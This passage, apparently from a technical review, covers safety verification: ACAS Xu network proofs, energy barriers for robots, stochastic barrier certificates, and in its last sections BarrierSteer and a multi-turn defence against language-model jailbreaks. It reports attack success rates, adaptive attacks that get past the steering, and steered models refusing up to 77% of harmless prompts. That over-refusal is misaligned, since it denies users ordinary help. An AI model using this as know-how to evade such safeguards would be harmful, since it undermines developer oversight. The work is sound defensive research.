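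In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved properties of these networks for whole ranges of inputs. Each network has 300 ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. For any fixed combination of active units, the network is a linear function, but there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations. The Reluplex algorithm extends the simplex method for linear constraints and considers a unit's two cases separately only when necessary. It proved, for example, that 42 of the networks never report "clear of conflict" in specified situations with the intruder directly ahead. It also found an input for which one network contradicted the table, a fault that the developers planned to remove by retraining. Because the program used rounded arithmetic, its proofs were not fully rigorous.

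Suppose a network always orders a turn when the intruder is directly ahead, but alternates between left and right every second. It satisfies the property that Katz and colleagues proved with Reluplex, yet the aircraft flies almost straight into the intruder. The proof is *open-loop* because it checks the network by itself. Safety depends on the *closed loop*, in which each advisory moves the aircraft and so changes the network's next input. Katz and colleagues noted that they had not yet shown that following the networks' advice avoids collisions.

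*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) showed that the compressed networks can fail to prevent collisions, even with perfect sensors, instant compliance with commands and an intruder flying straight at constant speed. Bak and Tran worked backward from collisions. They divided the collision states into small sets, computed where the aircraft could have been one second earlier, and ran the networks to see which of those earlier states would have produced the command needed to reach the collision. They repeated this until no earlier state remained or they reached one outside the system's operating range, where an encounter begins. To keep the search finite, they rounded the states before feeding them to the networks, then refined the rounding until they found collisions that also occurred with the original, unrounded inputs.

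The result concerns networks trained on an early prototype, not an operational product. Researchers still use these networks as a test case. For example, *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) bounds the probability that a network violates one of the open-loop properties.

### Proving the loop through the network

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, derive a closed-loop proof from an open-loop check. They start from a controller that has been proved safe in dL and may issue any advisory that passes a safety test. If a network's advisory passes that test in every state of the invariant, the network does only what the proved controller was allowed to do. This relation, called *refinement*, extends the safety guarantee to the network for unbounded time. The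 check involves only the network's inputs and outputs because the proof about the original controller already covers the motion. Katz and colleagues also checked inputs and outputs, but they did not derive the properties they checked from a proof about the aircraft's motion.

The safe regions have curved boundaries, while most network verifiers accept only linear constraints. Teuber and colleagues bound the curves with straight pieces, run an existing verifier, and then check each apparent violation exactly. They applied this method to networks that imitate the vertical version of ACAS X, using the region that Jeannin and colleagues had proved safe. They considered only intruders in level flight.

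When the previous advisory was "do not climb" or "do not descend", every new advisory was safe, apart from "clear of conflict", which the analysis ignored. After each of six stronger advisories, the method found thousands of regions with unsafe decisions. In one case, the advisory changed from a climb at 1,500 ft/min to a descent, which led to a near-collision 6 seconds later. Because the system switches networks when the advisory changes, the safe results for two networks do not guarantee that a whole encounter is safe. Even those two networks had counterexamples when the intruder was climbing or descending.

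The same work includes a network that steers an airship in gusty wind. The network performed very well on average in trials, but the analysis proved it unsafe in large parts of its input space, where only unlikely gusts would have exposed the fault.

Other closed-loop tools track the network and the physical system together, step by step. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of automated drug delivery, notes that the approximation errors in these tools build up with each step, which limits them to finite time horizons. Refinement avoids this limit but requires a controller already proved safe. The largest network that Teuber and colleagues had verified contained 270 units. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) applies the dL approach to a neural network that drives a car. *Closing the Loop* (2026) still describes the closed loop as harder to verify than the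 network alone, especially with nonlinear dynamics, and tries to apply fast network-verification methods to the whole loop.

### Pilots, sensors and intruders

Even a complete proof of the loop would hold only for encounters that match its specification. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after the collision avoidance system and air traffic control gave conflicting advice. A proof that assumes pilots obey the system doesn't cover a pilot who follows the controller instead. Assuming less favourable pilot behaviour makes the proof cover more pilots, but it can then guarantee safety from fewer states. When Jeannin and colleagues changed their assumption from the most to the least favourable pilot behaviour, the number of states with no safeable advisory rose from 11.0 billion to 14.2 billion.

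The analysis also assumes exact knowledge of both aircraft's positions and speeds. If the altitude difference in the first example could be wrong by 50 ft, the pilot would have to plan for a climb of 150 ft. That takes 6 seconds, so the last safe moment to start would come at 3,500 ft instead of 2,500 ft. Possible errors in the measured speeds would require starting even earlier.

The constraint set includes only one intruder and no terrain, so a descent into a hillside counts as safe. ACAS X handles terrain and coordination with other equipped aircraft by adjusting the scores during flight. The table comparison left out these adjustments, which can change the advisory the pilot receives.

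The assumption that the intruder flies straight is the hardest to defend, because the intruder is probably manoeuvring to avoid a collision too. If the intruder in the first example also climbs at 25 ft/s, the aircraft never gain vertical separation. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, therefore model the encounter as a game in which the pilot chooses an acceleration first, without knowing what the intruder will do. They prove that, from suitable starting states, the pilot has a strategy that avoids a near-collision whatever the intruder does within its limits. Those limits have to be tight enough for the pilot to counter the intruder's worst manoeuvre, because no strategy can guarantee escape from a strictly more agile aircraft.

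## Robots that must keep running for months

A robot that monitors a forest has to keep working for months, through hundreds of battery charges. Magnus Egerstedt, Gennaro Notomista and colleagues treat the robot's survival as a constraint, and the robot performs its task as far as that constraint allows. Notomista (2023), in *Design of robotic swarms for long-term environmental monitoring*, takes the idea from ecology, where studies have found that constraints determine how animals behave. Notomista also gives a mathematical reason for using constraints. A designer can add, multiply or weight objectives differently, and no single way of combining them is right, but constraints combine in only one way, which is to enforce them all. However, several constraints together may leave no admissible input, and Notomista lists feasibility among the open questions.

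### Enough charge to get home

Let E be the energy in the battery, E_min a reserve that the robot should never use, and ρ(p) an upper bound on the energy it needs to reach a charger from position p. The energy barrier in the survey by Ames and colleagues is

h = E − E_min − ρ(p).

When h is non-negative, the robot can reach the charger with its reserve intact.

Suppose a robot on open ground can move in any direction at up to 0.2 m/s and uses at most 4 watts, or 4 joules (J) per second. Driving straight to the charger at top speed then uses at most 4/0.2 = 20 J per metre, so ρ = 20r, where r is the distance to the charger. A robot 50 m away needs at least 2,000 J, which is 1,000 J for the drive plus a reserve of 1,000 J.

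At the highest power use, ḣ = −4 − 20ṙ. The CBF inequality ḣ ≥ −γh therefore limits how fast the robot may move away from the charger:

ṙ ≤ (γh − 4)/20.

If γ is 0.01 per second and the robot is 50 m from the charger with 2,800 J, then h is 800 and the limit on outward speed is 0.2 m/s, so the robot may drive in any direction. With 2,400 J the limit is zero, so it may circle the charger but not move further away. With 2,000 J the limit is −0.2 m/s, so it must drive straight back at full speed. As long as h stays non-negative, the robot will be back at the charger (r = 0) by the time E falls to the reserve.

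The robot can always stay within this limit because ρ matches its real speed and power use. If the designer had assumed that the robot used only 10 J per metre, it would have to return at 0.4 m/s to satisfy the inequality at h = 0, which is twice as fast as its motors allow.

Ames and colleagues add a barrier E_max − E against overcharging and another that keeps the robots a minimum distance apart. At each moment the controller then minimises the robots' total effort plus a penalty κδ², subject to

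ḣ ≥ −α(h)  (hard: energy and collisions),
ḣ_t ≥ −α(h_t) − δ  (soft: the task).

For monitoring, h_t is −J, where J measures how far points in the area are from the nearest robot. The variable δ has the same role as in cruise control, where it let the car fall short of the driver's chosen speed.

A solar robot has no fixed charger to return to. In *Persistification of Robotic Tasks*, Notomista and Egerstedt (2019) model light intensity as a field that varies with place and time, and the battery charges wherever the intensity exceeds a threshold. Their barrier, (E_chg − E)(E − E_min), keeps the charge between E_min and E_chg. They assume that the motors always draw maximum power, which makes the model conservative but removes the robot's velocity from ḣ, so they need a high-order CBF. The resulting inequality multiplies the velocity by the slope of the light field, so it gives the robot no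 direction to drive in where the field is flat, as it can be far from a charging station. The distance term ρ avoids this problem.

The energy barrier alone would let a robot leave the charger almost as soon as it arrived. Notomista and Egerstedt add a soft constraint that drives the battery towards full charge, with a weight that rises once charging has begun. In simulation, a robot with this constraint visited chargers less often and deviated less from its task overall.

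### Experiments in a laboratory and in a tree

Notomista and Egerstedt tested their controller on seven small wheeled robots at the Robotarium, a remotely accessible laboratory. The robots spread out over an area of 4.5 by 3.5 m with wireless chargers along one edge. Their measured battery levels stayed within the limits, but coverage worsened whenever some of them left to charge. In their survey, Ames and colleagues report an experiment with six robots, six charging stations and two further robots as moving obstacles, but the batteries were simulated. Notomista and Egerstedt's earlier *Constraint-Driven Coordinated Control of Multi-Robot Systems* (2018) describes a similar run in which each robot went through two charging cycles. Neither the survey nor the seven-robot paper states how long its run lasted or whether anyone had to intervene.

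More recent tests are similar in size. *Safe and Energy-Aware Multi-Robot Density Control via PDE-Constrained Optimization for Long-Duration Autonomy* (2026) used four robots in an indoor field 4 m across, and ten in simulation. These experiments show that the controllers send robots back to recharge in time over a few charges, but they provide little evidence about months of operation.

The best evidence on robots running for months comes from a single machine, SlothBot, a solar-powered robot that hung from a 100-foot cable in the Atlanta Botanical Garden and measured temperature, carbon dioxide and other conditions. It moved slowly, and only when it needed to reach a sunny spot. According to Georgia Tech (2021), Egerstedt expected it to survive a few months, and it lasted 13 months.

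People helped SlothBot keep running for those 13 months. Students visited for about an hour every week, more than 50 times in all, to bring the robot down and check its motors and batteries. In December it shut down and did not restart until a doctoral student removed faulty capacitors and rebuilt its circuits. As Notomista describes it, the software simply switches the robot between monitoring, sleeping and off, depending on its charge and the time elapsed. SlothBot's record therefore supports the general approach of putting survival first, but it doesn't test the barrier inequality.

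### What has to stay true

The energy guarantee has no time limit because the inequality depends only on the current state. If the guarantee protects the robot on its first trip, it also protects the robot on its thousandth, provided the model is still correct. However, several facts in the model can change over months.

Batteries lose capacity as they age. Suppose a robot's battery has lost 40% of its capacity, but the software still calculates the remaining energy from the capacity when new. At 50 m from the charger, the robot turns back when the calculated energy is 2,000 J. The battery actually holds 1,200 J, so the robot gets home with 200 J left. At 100 m, it turns back at a calculated 3,000 J, when the battery actually holds 1,800 J. The trip takes 2,000 J, so the robot stops 10 m short of the charger, even though the value of h calculated by its software was not yet negative when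 it turned back.

Maps also go out of date. If a new fence turns the 50 m trip into an 80 m detour, returning takes 1,600 J instead of 1,000 J. Fouad, Varadharajan and Beltrame (2023), in *Energy Sufficiency in Unknown Environments via Control Barrier Functions*, handle obstacles by applying the energy barrier along a smoothed version of an ordinary path planner's route. They tested this on real robots that located themselves and built a map as they moved. The robot still depends on the planned route staying open.

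The charger must be working and unoccupied when a robot needs it. A robot that arrives with exactly its 1,000 J reserve and continues to draw 4 watts can wait 250 seconds before its battery is empty. *Energy-Constrained Resilient Multi-Robot Coverage Control* (2025) avoids this problem by assuming that the station can serve several robots at once. *Adaptive Ergodic Search with Energy-Aware Scheduling for Persistent Multi-Robot Missions* (2025) instead schedules robots that share one mobile charging station. It also allows general nonlinear robot dynamics, whereas an earlier barrier method for sharing a charger assumed that robots can change velocity instantly.

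A barrier for battery charge also doesn't cover the condition of a robot's circuits, such as SlothBot's capacitors. Notomista has proposed an additional barrier for resilience and simulated it with six robots, two of which broke down, at 180 and 240 seconds. The added barrier helps a team continue its work when some robots fail, but it doesn't repair a robot that works alone, as SlothBot does.

### Why noise rules out most guarantees for all time

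The calculations so far assume a known limit on every disturbance. But engineers often model wind, wheel slip and sensor errors as normally distributed random noise, which has no upper limit. *Safety Verification of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems via Probabilistic Tube* (2025) points out that worst-case methods do not apply to such noise, and that even with bounded noise they can be too cautious because they allow for extremes that rarely occur.

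A system with unbounded noise will generally leave a bounded region eventually, with probability one. At every step there is some chance of a disturbance large enough to push the system out, whatever the controller does. If this chance is at least p > 0 from every state in the region, the probability of surviving N steps is at most (1 − p)^N, which tends to zero. Steinhardt and Tedrake, in *Finite-time Regional Verification of Stochastic Nonlinear Systems*, therefore reject worst-case verification for such systems and bound the probability of failure over a finite time. Exceptions to eventual escape include systems whose noise fades as they approach their target.

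Even a tiny chance of failure at each step matters over a long mission. If that chance is one in a million, the robot has about a 37% (e⁻¹) chance of surviving a million steps, which take less than 12 days at one step per second. To have a 99% chance of surviving a year, the robot needs a failure chance below about 3 in 10 billion per second.

A robot has a positive probability of surviving forever only if its chance of failure falls toward zero fast enough. Let p_t < 1 be the chance that it fails at step t, given that it has survived until then. The probability that it never fails is the product of the factors (1 − p_t), which is positive exactly when the sum of the p_t is finite. The table compares three cases.

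| Failure chance at step t | Sum over all steps | Chance of surviving a million steps | Chance of surviving forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | infinite | 37% | 0 |
| 10⁻³/t | infinite | 98.6% | 0 |
| 10⁻³/t² | 0.0016 | 99.84% | 99.84% |

A zero in the last column can be harmless in practice. In the middle row, where the failure chance is 10⁻³/t, survival stays above 50% for more than 10³⁰⁰ steps. But a robot with fixed hardware and steady noise resembles the top row at best, and wear makes its failure chance rise. Getting to the bottom row would take continual improvement, such as ever better sensors or ever wider margins.

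### Bounding the chance of failure

A stochastic barrier certificate bounds the probability of failure without computing it exactly. Prajna, Jadbabaie and Pappas (2007), in *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates*, introduced the method for systems in continuous time, but the argument is easiest to follow in steps. The designer looks for a function B of the state such that

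- B is at least 0 everywhere and at least 1 at every unsafe state;
- B is at most γ at the start;
- from every state that is not unsafe, the expected value of B at the next step is no higher than its current value.

A random quantity with the last property is a *supermartingale*. A gambler's money in a fair or unfavourable game is an example.

The proof of the bound treats the system as frozen once it reaches an unsafe state. The expected value of B then never rises, so after N steps it is still at most γ. If q is the probability that the system has failed by then, the failed runs contribute at least q to the expected value, because B is at least 1 in each of them, and the other runs contribute at least 0. So q ≤ γ. This bound does not depend on N, so it holds over an unbounded horizon.

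Such a certificate is useful only for systems whose noise dies down near the target. Steinhardt and Tedrake point out that otherwise no supermartingale of the required kind exists. Following work by Harold Kushner from the 1960s, they let the expected value of B rise by up to c at each step. After N steps it is at most γ + cN, and the same argument gives

q ≤ γ + cN.

If c changes over time, the sum of its values replaces cN. The bound can then cover an unbounded horizon if that sum is finite and small enough, which is similar to the condition on the p_t.

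Santoyo, Dutreix and Coogan (2019), in *A Barrier Function Approach to Finite-Time Stochastic System Verification and Control*, take into account that a stable system pulls B down when B is large. In continuous time, if the expected rate of change of B is at most −αB + β, with α positive and β no greater than α, the probability of failure within time T is at most

1 − (1 − γ)e^(−βT).

The simpler bound, γ + βT, eventually exceeds 1 and then carries no information. The exponential bound always stays below 1 when γ does.

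The choice of B often matters more than the choice of formula. Suppose a robot must stay within 1 m of the centre of a path. Each second, its controller removes 10% of its offset x, and the wind adds a random displacement with a standard deviation of 0.1 m. With B = x², the expected next value of B is 0.81x² + 0.01, so c is 0.01. An exponential function, B = (e^(8x²) − 1)/(e⁸ − 1), lowers c to about 0.00005. The table gives the resulting upper bounds on the chance that a robot starting at the centre leaves the path. The bound in the last row uses the exact distribution of x at each second and adds up the chances that the robot is off the path.

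| Method | 10 seconds | 100 seconds | 1 hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| B = x², linear bound | 10% | 100% | no information |
| B = x², bound of Santoyo and colleagues | 9.6% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| Exponential B, linear bound | 0.05% | 0.5% | 19% |
| Sum of exact chances | 0.0008% | 0.1% | 4.7% |

For most systems nobody knows the exact distribution, so a computer searches for B. The usual technique, *sum-of-squares programming*, writes each required inequality as a polynomial that must equal a sum of squares and so cannot be negative. Santoyo and colleagues search over polynomials and report that these gave tighter bounds in their tests than the exponential functions Steinhardt and Tedrake use. Higher-degree polynomials usually tighten the bound further but take longer to compute.

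Steinhardt and Tedrake tested their method on a pendulum balanced upright and given random kicks 100 times a second. They proved that, from a fairly large set of starting states, the chance of tilting more than 30° within an hour is below one in a thousand. For some starting states, they estimated the true chance to be as low as 10⁻¹⁰. They also studied a spoked wheel rolling down an uneven slope, a common simplified model of walking. The best certificate guaranteed at least a 50% chance of rolling through 12,647 impacts, while a calculation on a fine grid gave an average of 643,600 impacts before failure. The first figure is a bound on the median and the second is a mean, but the gap is large enough to show that a valid bound can be very cautious.

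### A theorem that promised too much

For a while, ordinary control barrier functions seemed able to do much better under noise. Clark's *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2020) included a theorem that a system stays safe forever with probability one if the expected rate of change of h is always at least −h. This is the usual CBF inequality with an average in place of ḣ, and several later papers relied on it.

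*Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) refuted the theorem with a simple system. A point moves along a line by Brownian motion, random movement with no preferred direction, and the safe set is x ≥ 0. With h = x, the expected rate of change of h is zero, which is at least −h throughout the safe set, so the condition holds. But the point can still cross zero. If it starts at 1 and its variance grows by 1 each second, it has a 32% chance of crossing within one second and a 92% chance within 100.

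The original proof divided time into intervals that start and end when h crosses a chosen level, and showed by induction that a bound holds on each one. But once Brownian motion reaches a level, it crosses that level infinitely many times in the period that follows, however short that period is. All the intervals therefore shrink to a single moment, so the induction never gets past that moment. The condition itself is too weak because it restricts only the average motion. Over a short time Δt, the average motion changes h in proportion to Δt, while noise changes it in proportion to √Δt, which is far larger.

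A similar theorem in the same paper concerned *reciprocal* barriers, the older kind that grows to infinity at the boundary. So and colleagues could not complete the original proof for these, but they found a different one, so the result stands. For the barrier 1/h, the condition is

μ ≥ σ²/h − h²α(h),

where μ is the expected rate of change of h, σ is the strength of the noise in h, and α is as in an ordinary CBF. Near the boundary, the controller has to push inward at a speed of about σ²/h. If noise alone would spread the robot's position by 0.1 m in one second, the required speed is 0.1 m/s at a distance of 10 cm from the boundary, 1 m/s at 1 cm and 10 m/s at 1 mm. No real motor can keep this up. *Safety-Critical Control of Stochastic Systems using Stochastic Control Barrier Functions* (2021) likewise notes that the inputs must be unbounded at the boundary.

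Unlimited force isn't enough either, because the push also has to grow fast enough. In the case that So and colleagues consider, the ratio of the push to σ² is kh^(−p), where k is a positive constant. If p is below 1 and the noise does not fade out, the system can still reach the boundary. If p is above 1, or p equals 1 and k is at least ½, it never does.

### The best current bounds

When motors are limited and noise is persistent, the remaining option is to make the finite-horizon bound on the probability of failure as tight as possible. In discrete time, a recursion gives this probability exactly. It assigns every unsafe state the value 1 and every other state the average value of its possible successors, and repeats this once for each step of the horizon. Chen, Li and Yin (2025), in *On the Construction of Barrier Certificates*, show that earlier certificates bound this exact solution,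 but that their conditions are needlessly strict at unsafe states. The paper's relaxed conditions are strictly less conservative and give tighter bounds. *Refined Barrier Conditions for Finite-Time Safety and Reach-Avoid Guarantees in Stochastic Systems* (2025) also develops new finite-time conditions for discrete-time systems.

For continuous time, *Sufficient and Necessary Smooth Barrier-Like Conditions for Continuous-Time Finite-Horizon Safety Verification* (Xue, 2026) proves that a certificate is both sufficient and necessary, apart from borderline cases. Suppose the designer wants the probability of leaving the safe set before time T to be at most 1%. If the true probability is strictly below 1% for every starting state, some polynomial in the state and time certifies the 1% bound. When polynomials also describe the dynamics and the sets, a sum-of-squares search over increasing degrees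 will eventually find a certificate, under a standard algebraic assumption. Nobody knows the required degree in advance, so an unsuccessful search up to degree 10 does not show that the system is unsafe.

Xue's theorem requires a bounded safe set with a smooth boundary and noise that acts in every direction of the state space. A robot whose state includes position and velocity often violates the noise condition, because gusts change its velocity directly but its position only through the velocity. The theorem also assumes that the noise distribution is known. *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* (2026) addresses the case where the distribution is unknown.

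Finite-horizon certificates suit robots that people maintain. If each of SlothBot's weekly inspections had returned it to a state covered by a one-week certificate, a failure bound of 0.19% per week would have been enough for a 90% chance of lasting 13 months. The certificate would have had to cover the capacitors as well as the battery.

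## Learned barriers, from small robots to language models

Sum-of-squares programming can search for a barrier only when polynomials describe the problem, and grid methods run out of memory at about six dimensions. For systems that neither can handle, engineers often train a neural network to serve as the barrier function h. They train it on a sample of states, check that the barrier conditions hold at every other state too, and then use it as a filter that corrects inputs while the system runs. Without the check, the network is only a candidate barrier and doesn't certify that the system is safe. Engineers can do the check for small robots, but the methods for language models described below skip it.

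### Training a barrier and checking it everywhere

In *SEEV*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2024) train a network to minimise a loss, which measures how badly the network violates the conditions on the sampled states. A safe state adds max(0, ε − h) to the loss, where ε is a small margin, and an unsafe state adds max(0, ε + h). With ε = 0.1, an unsafe state where h = 0.05 adds 0.15, and one where h = −0.3 adds nothing. Another term penalises states where no input satisfies the CBF inequality unless the inequality is relaxed.

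*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) gives two conditions that remain to be proved after training. The function h must be negative at every state outside the constraint set. At every state inside it, either h must be negative or some admissible input must satisfy the CBF inequality.

A satisfiability solver such as dReal can prove that a learned barrier meets its conditions by showing that no state violates them. Zhang and colleagues note that dReal can typically handle only three dimensions or small networks.

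*Bound propagation* is faster because it replaces the exact formula with simpler bounds. Suppose that ḣ + α(h) equals x² − x + 0.3, which has a minimum of 0.05, and must be non-negative for x between 0 and 1. Interval analysis bounds each term separately. Since x² is at least 0 and −x is at least −1, it gives a lower bound of −0.7, and it has to cut the interval into about 20 pieces to prove the condition. Linear bound propagation replaces x² with a straight line that lies below it, x − 0.25. The x terms cancel, leaving a lower bound of 0.05, which proves the condition in one step. In a neural network, the method bounds each operation by straight lines and carries these bounds through the layers.

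If the bound is still too loose, the verifier splits the region and tries each part again, which is called *branch and bound*. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that processes tens of thousands of regions at once on a graphics processor. A barrier in continuous time also requires bounds on the network's gradient, which Vertovec and colleagues added. They certified a network with layers of 128, 256 and 128 units in 145 seconds, while dReal timed out on the same network. Their hardest benchmark took 36 minutes and 3 million regions.

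SEEV uses an exact method for ReLU networks, which are piecewise linear like those for ACAS Xu. A network with four layers of 16 units has 2⁶⁴ combinations of active and inactive units, but by Nagumo's theorem only those that occur on the boundary h = 0 matter. SEEV finds one linear piece of the boundary, then switches one unit at a time to find the neighbouring pieces. It checks every piece, and the kinks where pieces meet, to confirm that an admissible input can keep the system inside the safe region.

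For an eight-dimensional benchmark system and a network of this size, the boundary had 3,984 pieces, and SEEV completed the whole check in 22.4 seconds. An earlier exact method and two satisfiability solvers had not finished after three hours. For a six-dimensional model of a spacecraft approaching another, and a network with four layers of 8 units, SEEV took 60.1 seconds.

The number of pieces largely determines how long verification takes. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) likewise reports that listing the pieces takes most of the time. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a term to the loss that favours boundaries with fewer pieces. At its strongest setting, the term reduced the spacecraft's boundary from 6,371 pieces to 627 without shrinking the safe set. When a check fails, training resumes with the violating state added to the sample.

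### How large verified systems are in 2026

The largest verified systems have thousands of dimensions, but they have a special structure. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) certified a network of oscillators with 13,659 state variables and a traffic network with 1,000. The method needs *monotone* dynamics, which in a traffic network means that more cars now never lead to fewer cars later. It also needs an unsafe set with no upper limit, so that if a state is unsafe, so is every state with at least as many cars on each road.

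Under these conditions, checking a single state can be enough to check a whole box of states. A box in 1,000 dimensions has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ corners, but if the corner with the most cars on every road leads to no violation, no other state in the box does either. Alavi and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, the number of simulator runs grows only in proportion to the dimension. The warehouse from the first section does not meet the second condition as it stands, because both too little and too much stock are unsafe.

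Without such structure, the computation required still grows quickly with dimension. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026), which verifies functions that prove convergence instead of safety, calls very high-dimensional nonlinear systems an open problem for branch and bound. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes neural safety certificates as a benchmark and notes that their conditions must hold over the entire state space.

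### Hidden states as the state of a system

In *Barrier Steering*, Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) apply barriers to language models with a method called BarrierSteer. A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time. For each token, every layer computes a list of numbers called a *hidden state*, which depends on all the text so far. BarrierSteer treats the hidden state z at layer 20 as the state of a dynamical system. In Qwen2-1.5B, the smallest model tested, z has 1,536 components.

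Tran and colleagues collected training data from the models' responses to prompts covering 320 harmful behaviours. An automated classifier labelled each response as safe or unsafe, and every token's hidden state received the label of the whole response. This gave about 2.75 million labelled states per model. The barrier consists of four networks, h₁ to h₄. Training pushes all four outputs to be non-negative at safe states and at least one to be below a negative margin at unsafe states. For Qwen2-1.5B, the four networks have 23.6 million parameters in total, whereas SEEV's eight-dimensional example had fewer than a thousand.

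BarrierSteer combines the four into one smooth function,

H = −(1/κ) ln(e^(−κh₁) + … + e^(−κh₄)),

which is never larger than the smallest of them. If any hₖ is negative at the current state z_t, the method changes that state. The model's own step from the previous token is v = z_t − z_{t−1}. BarrierSteer replaces v with the nearest step u that satisfies ∇H · u ≥ −αH. With a single constraint, this quadratic program has an explicit solution:

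u = v + λ∇H, where λ = max(0, −αH − ∇H · v)/|∇H|².

The new hidden state is z_{t−1} + u, and the model continues from there.

For example, suppose that z has two components, H = 1 − z₁ and α = 0.1. The state moves from (0.8, 0) to (1.4, 0.5), where H is −0.4. The formula gives λ = 0.64 and u = (−0.04, 0.5), so the corrected state is (0.76, 0.5), which is back inside the set. The correction doesn't change the second component of the step, which runs parallel to the boundary. If z₁ had moved from 1.3 to 1.4 instead, the same rule would have corrected it only to 1.26, which is still outside. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that a single correction may not reach the safe set.

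In cruise control, a larger α let the car approach the boundary faster. BarrierSteer acts only when a barrier is already negative. A larger α then requires a faster return to the safe region, which makes the steering stronger.

### What full control assumes away

BarrierSteer models the dynamics as ż = u, so the hidden state has no motion of its own and the controller can move it in any direction at any speed. Wherever the gradient of H is nonzero, a large enough u satisfies the CBF condition, so nearly any smooth classifier qualifies as a CBF, regardless of what it has learned. The training loss therefore doesn't need SEEV's term for admissible inputs. Kim's robots likewise never collided when the controller could set their velocity directly.

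A language model's next hidden state depends on which token the model picks and on how its layers process the whole text. The local approximation ż = u leaves out both. Tran and colleagues prove that the set H ≥ 0 is forward invariant only under this approximation, and they recompute the correction at every token. The theorem therefore covers the correction just made, but not where the next token will take the state.

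### Attack success, usefulness and speed

Tran and colleagues tested four models against ten *jailbreaks*, attacks that try to make a model produce harmful text. Nine of the attacks are fixed. These also supplied the training data, but the test used 80 different harmful behaviours. The tenth attack adapts to the defended model and was not used in training. The table gives percentages without and with BarrierSteer. The last three columns show how often the model refused harmless prompts and how it scored on a general-knowledge test (MMLU) and on school arithmetic problems (GSM8K).

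| Model | Fixed attacks succeed | Adaptive attack succeeds | Harmless prompts refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5 → 0.0 | 70 → 53 | 28.0 → 32.0 | 71.9 → 71.9 | 74.2 → 73.7 |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2 → 0.8 | 74 → 20 | 20.4 → 21.0 | 64.7 → 63.1 | 64.2 → 62.6 |
| Llama-2-7B | 6.1 → 1.3 | 72 → 2 | 41.6 → 43.4 | 46.5 → 46.6 | 20.9 → 20.9 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9 → 0.7 | 62 → 25 | 27.6 → 29.4 | 55.7 → 55.7 | 24.9 → 13.0 |

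The fixed attacks almost stopped working, with little loss of general knowledge. Qwen2's arithmetic score fell by half, but the barrier may not be the cause, since the score was just as low at a tenth of the steering strength and under three other steering methods.

Results against the adaptive attack depend heavily on the model and on α. The paper gives α = 0.01 for all its main results, but the main figures for Ministral and Llama 2 match the appendix's figures for α = 0.1. At 0.01, the attack succeeded against Ministral 61% of the time. On Qwen2, raising α from 0.01 to 0.1 cut the attack's success rate to 13%, but the model then refused 60% of harmless prompts. On Gemma, the attack succeeded at least 64% of the time even with much stronger steering.

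BarrierSteer is fast because it computes each correction with an explicit formula, whereas SaP, an earlier method, runs an optimisation each time. Tran and colleagues measured speed only on Qwen2-1.5B, where each correction took 2.4 milliseconds with BarrierSteer and 140 to 191 milliseconds with SaP. Generating a full set of responses took 35 seconds without steering, 39 with BarrierSteer and 102 with SaP.

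### Activations and meanings

Tran and colleagues say their guarantee depends on the barriers capturing the intended safety property. An engineer can check this for a robot. "At least half a metre from the wall" can be written as a formula in the robot's position, so a solver can prove that every state with h ≥ 0 satisfies it. Nobody has a formula for harmful text in terms of 1,536 activations, so although a verifier could in principle prove facts about the network H, it could not prove that the region H ≥ 0 contains only states that lead to acceptable text.

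The barrier's link to harmful text is indirect. If a response turns harmful in its last sentence, the hidden states from its harmless opening are labelled unsafe too. The automated classifier that labelled the training responses also judged the test responses, so both the boundary and the score depend on what it classifies as harmful. The layers after layer 20 can also still turn a state that the barrier accepts into unsafe text. Tran and colleagues concede this and rule out a worst-case guarantee.

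In defence of its approach, BarrierSteer points to the held-out behaviours and to other research in which classifiers on hidden states have been useful in production systems. The direction of the correction also matters. When a test on Gemma used the same learned barrier only to decide when to intervene, and then applied a fixed correction, the nine fixed attacks still succeeded 12.5 to 18.2% of the time, compared with zero for BarrierSteer. The learned region is therefore connected to harmful output, at least for prompts like those in the tests.

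Another of their experiments makes it less clear what the region represents. They trained a separate barrier on Qwen2-1.5B for each of 14 kinds of harm and tested each one on all 14. Without steering, the model gave harmful responses 22.8% of the time. A barrier trained only on copyright violations reduced this to 5.7%, although most of the test prompts had nothing to do with copyright. The barrier may have learned some general feature of harmful requests, or the steering may simply have disrupted the model's answers. The experiment used a steering strength of α = 1, at which Qwen2 refused 77% of harmless prompts in the earlier tests.

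All 14 barriers together reduced the harmful rate to 0.86%. But with the chosen κ of 0.01, H is about −264 even when every barrier is zero. Once any barrier turns negative, the rule therefore requires a far larger correction than that barrier alone would. Tran and colleagues report only harmful rates for this experiment, so the effect on usefulness is unknown.

### A barrier for whole conversations

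BarrierSteer corrects individual tokens, but some attacks unfold over several turns of a conversation. *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks* (Hu, Robey and Liu, 2026) therefore treats each turn as one step of the system. A standard language tool converts every query and response into a list of numbers. A network f, trained on recorded conversations with GPT-3.5-turbo, updates the state of the conversation, xₖ = f(xₖ₋₁, uₖ), where uₖ is the user's query at turn k.

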